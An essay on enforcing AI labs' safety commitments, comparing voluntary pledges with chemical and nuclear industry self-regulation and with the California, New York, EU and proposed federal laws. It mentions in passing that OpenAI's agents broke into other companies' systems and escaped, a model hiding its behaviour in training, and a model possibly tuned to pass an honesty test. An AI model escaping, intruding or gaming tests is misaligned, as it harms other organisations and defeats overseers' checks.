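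Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". They have reason to be suspicious, since a broad exemption could let the largest labs agree on prices or shut out smaller competitors while claiming to protect the public. A narrower exemption could cover only a published limit, for a fixed period, with officials present at the talks. Amodei has asked for something similar, saying the government should mediate the labs' discussions "or at least enable" them.

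### Labs that stay outside

Even a lawful agreement might leave out a lab that matters. Suppose each of the five labs is independently 80% likely to sign. A pledge that needs all five would take effect 33% of the time, compared with 74% for one that needs at least four. But under the payoffs in the example, four labs that paused while the fifth carried on would lose 8 each. A lower threshold helps only if the remaining lab is too far behind to spoil the pause, or if the pause is short.

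The same reasoning applies to China. American labs could keep most of their lead over Chinese labs if they paused together for a few weeks, but not if they paused for a year. A longer pause would need Chinese labs to join, or a rule ending it when an outsider came too close. Such a rule resembles an escape clause, and it would require the labs to agree on how far ahead they were.

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, another LessWrong post, suggests that Chinese labs might agree to lengthen the time between major models because a few weeks' delay could harm them less than the American leaders, especially if they could use the time to catch up. The post compares this to the Soviet Union's interest in arms control talks when it was slightly behind the United States. But the better an agreement is for labs that are catching up, the less reason the leaders have to sign it. An agreement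 would suit both sides only if each feared an accident or an unrestrained race more than a change in their relative positions.

### Deciding whether the condition has been met

Labs can easily confirm that five companies have signed a pledge, but confirming that all five have paused is harder, and deciding when they may resume could be harder still. Pachocki's proposal pairs a measurable limit with a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and labs could disagree about the milestone even if they agreed on the perplexity scores. A lab with a new model ready to train would have a reason to say that its monitoring was good enough.

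Larsen and colleagues want a third party to make these decisions, but Pachocki doesn't name one. Without a third party, disagreements could stay unresolved, as the dispute between OpenAI and its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex did. Under a joint pledge, every other signatory would also have to decide whether to treat a disputed release as a breach and resume its own work.

An outside inspector could settle the facts, but the labs would still need to agree on what happens while the inspector works. If the pause continues during a dispute, a lagging lab could prolong it by raising repeated objections. If the pause lapses, any signatory could end it by starting a dispute. A short deadline for the inspector's ruling, with the pause continuing until then, would limit both kinds of abuse.

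## Making it costly to leave: law, outside audits and company governance

A conditional pledge can bring labs into an agreement together, but it does little to stop one leaving later. Companies keep voluntary promises mostly to avoid embarrassment, and leaving becomes less embarrassing as others do it. A fine, or the loss of a licence or insurance, is just as severe however many others have left.

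Suppose a lab gains g by leaving a pledge. If it goes first, it loses R in reputation. Once a share x of the others has gone, it loses only R(1 − x). It also pays a fixed penalty, L. The lab leaves when

g > R(1 − x) + L, which means x > 1 − (g − L)/R.

If g is 6 and R is 10, the lab's threshold is 40% with no fixed penalty and 60% with a penalty of 2. If the penalty is more than 6, the lab stays even after everyone else has left.

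### Chemical companies and nuclear operators

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself without penalties. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 or so members made most of the industry's output, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to accept ten principles and more than 100 management practices. But members set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

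King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies, adjusting for size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. From 1990 to 1996, members cut their emissions no faster than they had before the programme, while the rest of the industry began cutting emissions faster. In some of the statistical models, membership appears to have slowed improvement, but the effect disappears in a model that accounts for lasting differences between companies. It is therefore safer to conclude only that the programme did not help.

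King and Lenox also found no sign that cleaner companies were leaving to avoid sharing a reputation with dirtier ones. Responsible Care was therefore a stable pledge, perhaps because it required so little of its members, but it achieved little.

In 2005 the programme began to require certification by an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. A working paper on accidents, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant effect either. One possible reason is that the original codes required certain procedures but set no emissions limits, so an auditor who checked procedures could approve a plant whose emissions had not changed.

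Nuclear operators built something stricter. In December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, describes its method:

1. About 20 inspectors examine each nuclear site every two years. A third are permanent staff, and the rest are on loan from the industry. Those who join for a single inspection cannot come from the company being inspected.
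2. The inspection takes five to six weeks, including two on site.
3. INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president reveals all the grades to the operators' chief executives in a private room, and an executive whose site received a 4 has to explain why on the spot.
4. The industry's insurer sees the grades and charges better sites lower premiums.
5. If INPO finds serious problems at a plant, it notifies the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

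An operator that left INPO would have to satisfy the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its insurance anyway. No operator had left by the time the national commission reported. INPO showed its power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984, its inspectors found pervasive safety problems there, including staff asleep on the job. The regulator eventually ordered a shutdown, an INPO panel condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

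The nuclear industry's safety record has improved greatly since the 1980s. It is uncertain how much of that is due to INPO, because federal regulation also changed after Three Mile Island and every American operator joined INPO, leaving no comparison group. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has also questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The oil industry's equivalent, the American Petroleum Institute, was worse. It wrote drilling standards while lobbying against regulation, and an industry representative told the national commission that its standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator".

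According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often on outside checks. INPO had a regulator, an insurer and expert inspectors. Responsible Care had none of these at first, and adding an auditor alone seems to have made little difference.

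Even INPO may be vulnerable to newcomers. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. The regulator's chair has defended a plan for fewer government inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture, which INPO helped to create.

AI labs would find peer inspection harder than nuclear operators do. Most utilities sell power in different regions, so they lose little by showing one another how they work. A lab that let in a rival's inspectors would be showing them its trade secrets.

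### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California, New York and the European Union have all made safety frameworks, once voluntary, a legal requirement. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and much of the same language, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

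The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. A company therefore gains much less by leaving the Code than it would by leaving the Seoul commitments.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
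| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Changing a framework | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Update yearly, or sooner after a material change | Send the new version to the EU's AI Office, with reasons |
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |

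When xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks in 2025, neither gave clear reasons. A large developer that did this now would break California law, because SB 53 requires it to explain changes to its framework. But the law sets no test for whether a reason is good enough, so a lab could weaken a safeguard and explain that its rivals had done the same.

The American penalties are small. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The largest European fine on that revenue would be $600 million. SB 53's drafters had wanted a maximum of $10 million, but an analysis for the California Legislature lists a cut to that figure among the late amendments. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes similar cuts in New York, from $10 million and $30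 million.

The disclosure and bad publicity from a lawsuit can hurt a company more than a fine. In September 2026, California's attorney general, the only official who can enforce SB 53, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation he opened after its agents broke into other companies' systems, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 15 November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A state can also make such claims under older laws against deceiving the public, so the case may not settle what a company's own framework obliges it to do.

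### Four disputes about what a framework requires

The disputes that Gallagher collects show how far a duty on companies to follow their own frameworks would reach. The simplest is xAI's release of a coding model that failed the honesty test in the company's framework. SB 53 could not have applied, because xAI released the model in August 2025, a month before the governor signed the law. A numerical limit is the easiest kind to enforce, but a court would still have had to decide whether this one covered coding models, which xAI denied. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the 50% limit. This could mean that the limit worked, or that xAI optimised for the test.

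OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, when SB 53 was in force. In the introduction to its safety report, the company said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI broke both its promise and the law if the framework required more, but may have broken neither if the wording was ambiguous, as the company maintains. SB 53 exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would help OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public, though not against a charge of failing to comply.

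Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises to run new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier tests applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests and found Deep Think safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher suspects the updated Deep Think was already running on that model.

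SB 53 requires a report when a company releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one, but the company uses its own framework to define which modifications are substantial. Google could therefore defend a broad reading of "existing model" by citing its own criteria.

Anthropic avoided this kind of dispute by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes the framework, which was written to meet the new law, as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause two months later, that promise was in the voluntary policy, which the law did not require the company to follow.

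### Why an enforceable promise may be a smaller one

Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to be cautious. Once breaking a promise brings a penalty, a company can reduce its risk more cheaply by promising less than by behaving better.

In an invented example, a company chooses how strict a promise to make, from 0 to 10. Each level earns it 1 unit of goodwill. The chance that it fails to keep a promise of level s is s²/200, and failure costs it P. It does best by maximising

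s − Ps²/200, which gives s = 100/P.

| Cost of breaking the promise | Level the company promises | Chance of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 50 | 2 | 2% |

Judged only by the number of broken promises, the highest penalty would seem to have worked best. If the law required every company to promise at least level 6, raising the penalty could no longer push promises below that level, and companies would have more reason to spend money on keeping them.

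Competition makes the problem worse. SB 53 holds each lab to the framework it writes, so a lab that writes a demanding one restricts itself but not its competitors. A one-sided commitment doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because the other players can still gain by defecting. A lab can consistently want strict rules for everyone and still write a weak framework for itself, which fits both Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its response to the law.

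Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, thinks the law's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength. He argues that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know the best standard, so the people who build it should take the lead. Anthropic's trouble meeting its own security requirements supports his argument, because a legislature that had copied those requirements into law would have had to repeal them or stop the industry.

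Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but denies that companies must therefore write their own. In American accounting, for example, an independent board of experts sets the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. This would answer Ball's point about speed better than a fixed statute. But if labs could choose among the private bodies, they might choose the most lenient, so the government would also have to police the bodies.

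### Federal bills and Amodei's proposals

A federal law could set the same minimum standard for every American lab. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks in their place. But by 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

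- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in the version that OpenAI backed in September, would require labs to bring outside evaluators into their development work, as Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the labs and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

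An approval rule affects labs' thresholds for abandoning safety commitments more than any fine does. A lab that needs permission to release a model cannot escape that requirement by pointing out that its rivals have dropped their commitments. It also has less reason to fear being the only careful company, at least within the United States.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that publishing safety plans was no longer enough and that the government should regulate powerful models roughly as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, with protections against political favouritism. In November he also proposed a power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps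 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

In September, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the labs to negotiate a common limit on their pace immediately, without waiting for Congress, and to let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. The sponsors of the strongest state laws were thus asking for another voluntary agreement, although they stressed that it should not replace legislation.

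### Who appoints the auditor

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an outside audit. Earlier versions of both bills did, with California's independent audits starting in 2030, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A company must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it could answer that it hardly uses them.

Amodei's September proposal would give embedded evaluators "employee-like access", so they could check whether a lab was following its own commitments as well as what its finished model could do. For example, an outside tester given Deep Think for a week could measure its abilities, but an evaluator inside Google could also have asked which model it ran on.

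Hassabis proposed an industry standards body in July, and by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test models before release. He based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI body that labs could leave freely would be closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Musk suggested instead that leading labs, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals would have the expertise and a strong motive to look for faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them.

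Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants common standards of measurement, a way to report failures to outsiders, and a duty to fix them. The chemical industry's experience with certification supports her view.

The auditor's incentives matter too. Suppose a lab pays an auditor $2 million a year and would probably keep it for five more years if it approved the next model. Refusing would cost the auditor $10 million in fees. If approving an unsafe model would cost it $50 million if discovered, it has a financial reason to refuse only when the chance of discovery is above 20%. If a standards body appointed the auditor and the lab couldn't dismiss it, refusing would cost it nothing, and even a small chance of discovery would give it a financial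 reason to refuse.

The White House Accord lets each company hire its own auditor. INPO's members also pay for their inspections, but they fund the institute jointly, so no single operator can switch to a more lenient inspector. Labs could copy this by paying into a common fund in proportion to their revenue or computing power. Auditors would then not have to fear losing one client, though the labs together might still cut their budget.

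### Trusts, boards and whistleblowers

An auditor can report that a lab is about to break a commitment, but someone inside the company must have the power to stop it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. According to Fortune's account of the filing for Anthropic's public share sale in October 2026, a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders keep that vote even if they give away their other shares, and each has pledged to give away 80% of them. They lose it if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

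This arrangement helps Anthropic resist pressure from investors, who could not vote out a board for delaying a profitable model. It offers less protection if the founders and trustees change their minds. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The trust's power has no end date, but its terms can be amended.

Some of the checks in Anthropic's policy involve people outside its leadership. Williams and Freund note that staff can report suspected violations anonymously, that a third party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, and that ordinary employees can read the unredacted Risk Reports. A misleading report is harder to sustain when several thousand informed people can read it than when only a dozen can.

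OpenAI is partly accountable to public officials because it made formal commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. Its non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business, who must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A foundation safety committee can halt a release even if the company's framework would allow it.

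Because OpenAI made these promises to law enforcers, it can't withdraw them as easily as it can edit a framework. But the promises don't ensure that the committee will use its powers in time. The committee has to learn of a problem first, and its members have to be willing to overrule colleagues. It already had its powers when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and when the company's agents escaped.

Whistleblowers can supply the missing information. SB 53 bars labs from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large labs must also let these employees report anonymously through an internal channel and give those who do monthly updates. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same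 without the report.

The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer who notices during training that a model is hiding its behaviour may not. Late amendments also removed contractors. Winshell (2025) criticises this narrowing in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, and dangerous conduct isn't always illegal. New York's final law left out whistleblower protections.

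SB 53 also keeps these reports out of the public record. Officials may pass them to other agencies, but the public will see only an anonymous yearly summary. This protects the employee, and it means a report can alert a regulator without reassuring or alarming rival labs in a way that would change their decisions.

### Matching the remedy to the weakness

| Why a pledge fails | What would help most | What could still defeat it |
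|---|---|---|
| A lab fears being the only one to slow down | A legal minimum for every lab, or a conditional pledge with shared inspectors | A strong competitor abroad |
| Leaving or cheating pays | Fines that rise with revenue, or a need for approval before release | A prize larger than the penalty, or poor detection |
| A lab quietly reinterprets its promise | Embedded evaluators, protected whistleblowers and an outside body to rule on disputed wording | An auditor whom the lab chooses and can dismiss |
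| A government pushes a lab to give way | Independent courts, owners who can accept a loss, and rivals that also refuse | Slow courts, or a rival ready to take the contract |

Labs that want to pause together need the first remedy more than the second, because a heavy fine for breaking its own promise would mostly lead a lab to promise less. Fines and inspections become more useful once a promise already binds everyone.

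The remedies for competitive pressure can make state pressure worse. A government that can withhold approval from an unsafe model can also threaten to withhold it from a lab that refuses military work. Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers he names, but officials could still describe a political dispute as a safety problem. A court would then have to decide whether to believe them, and the two courts that ruled on Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department disagreed.
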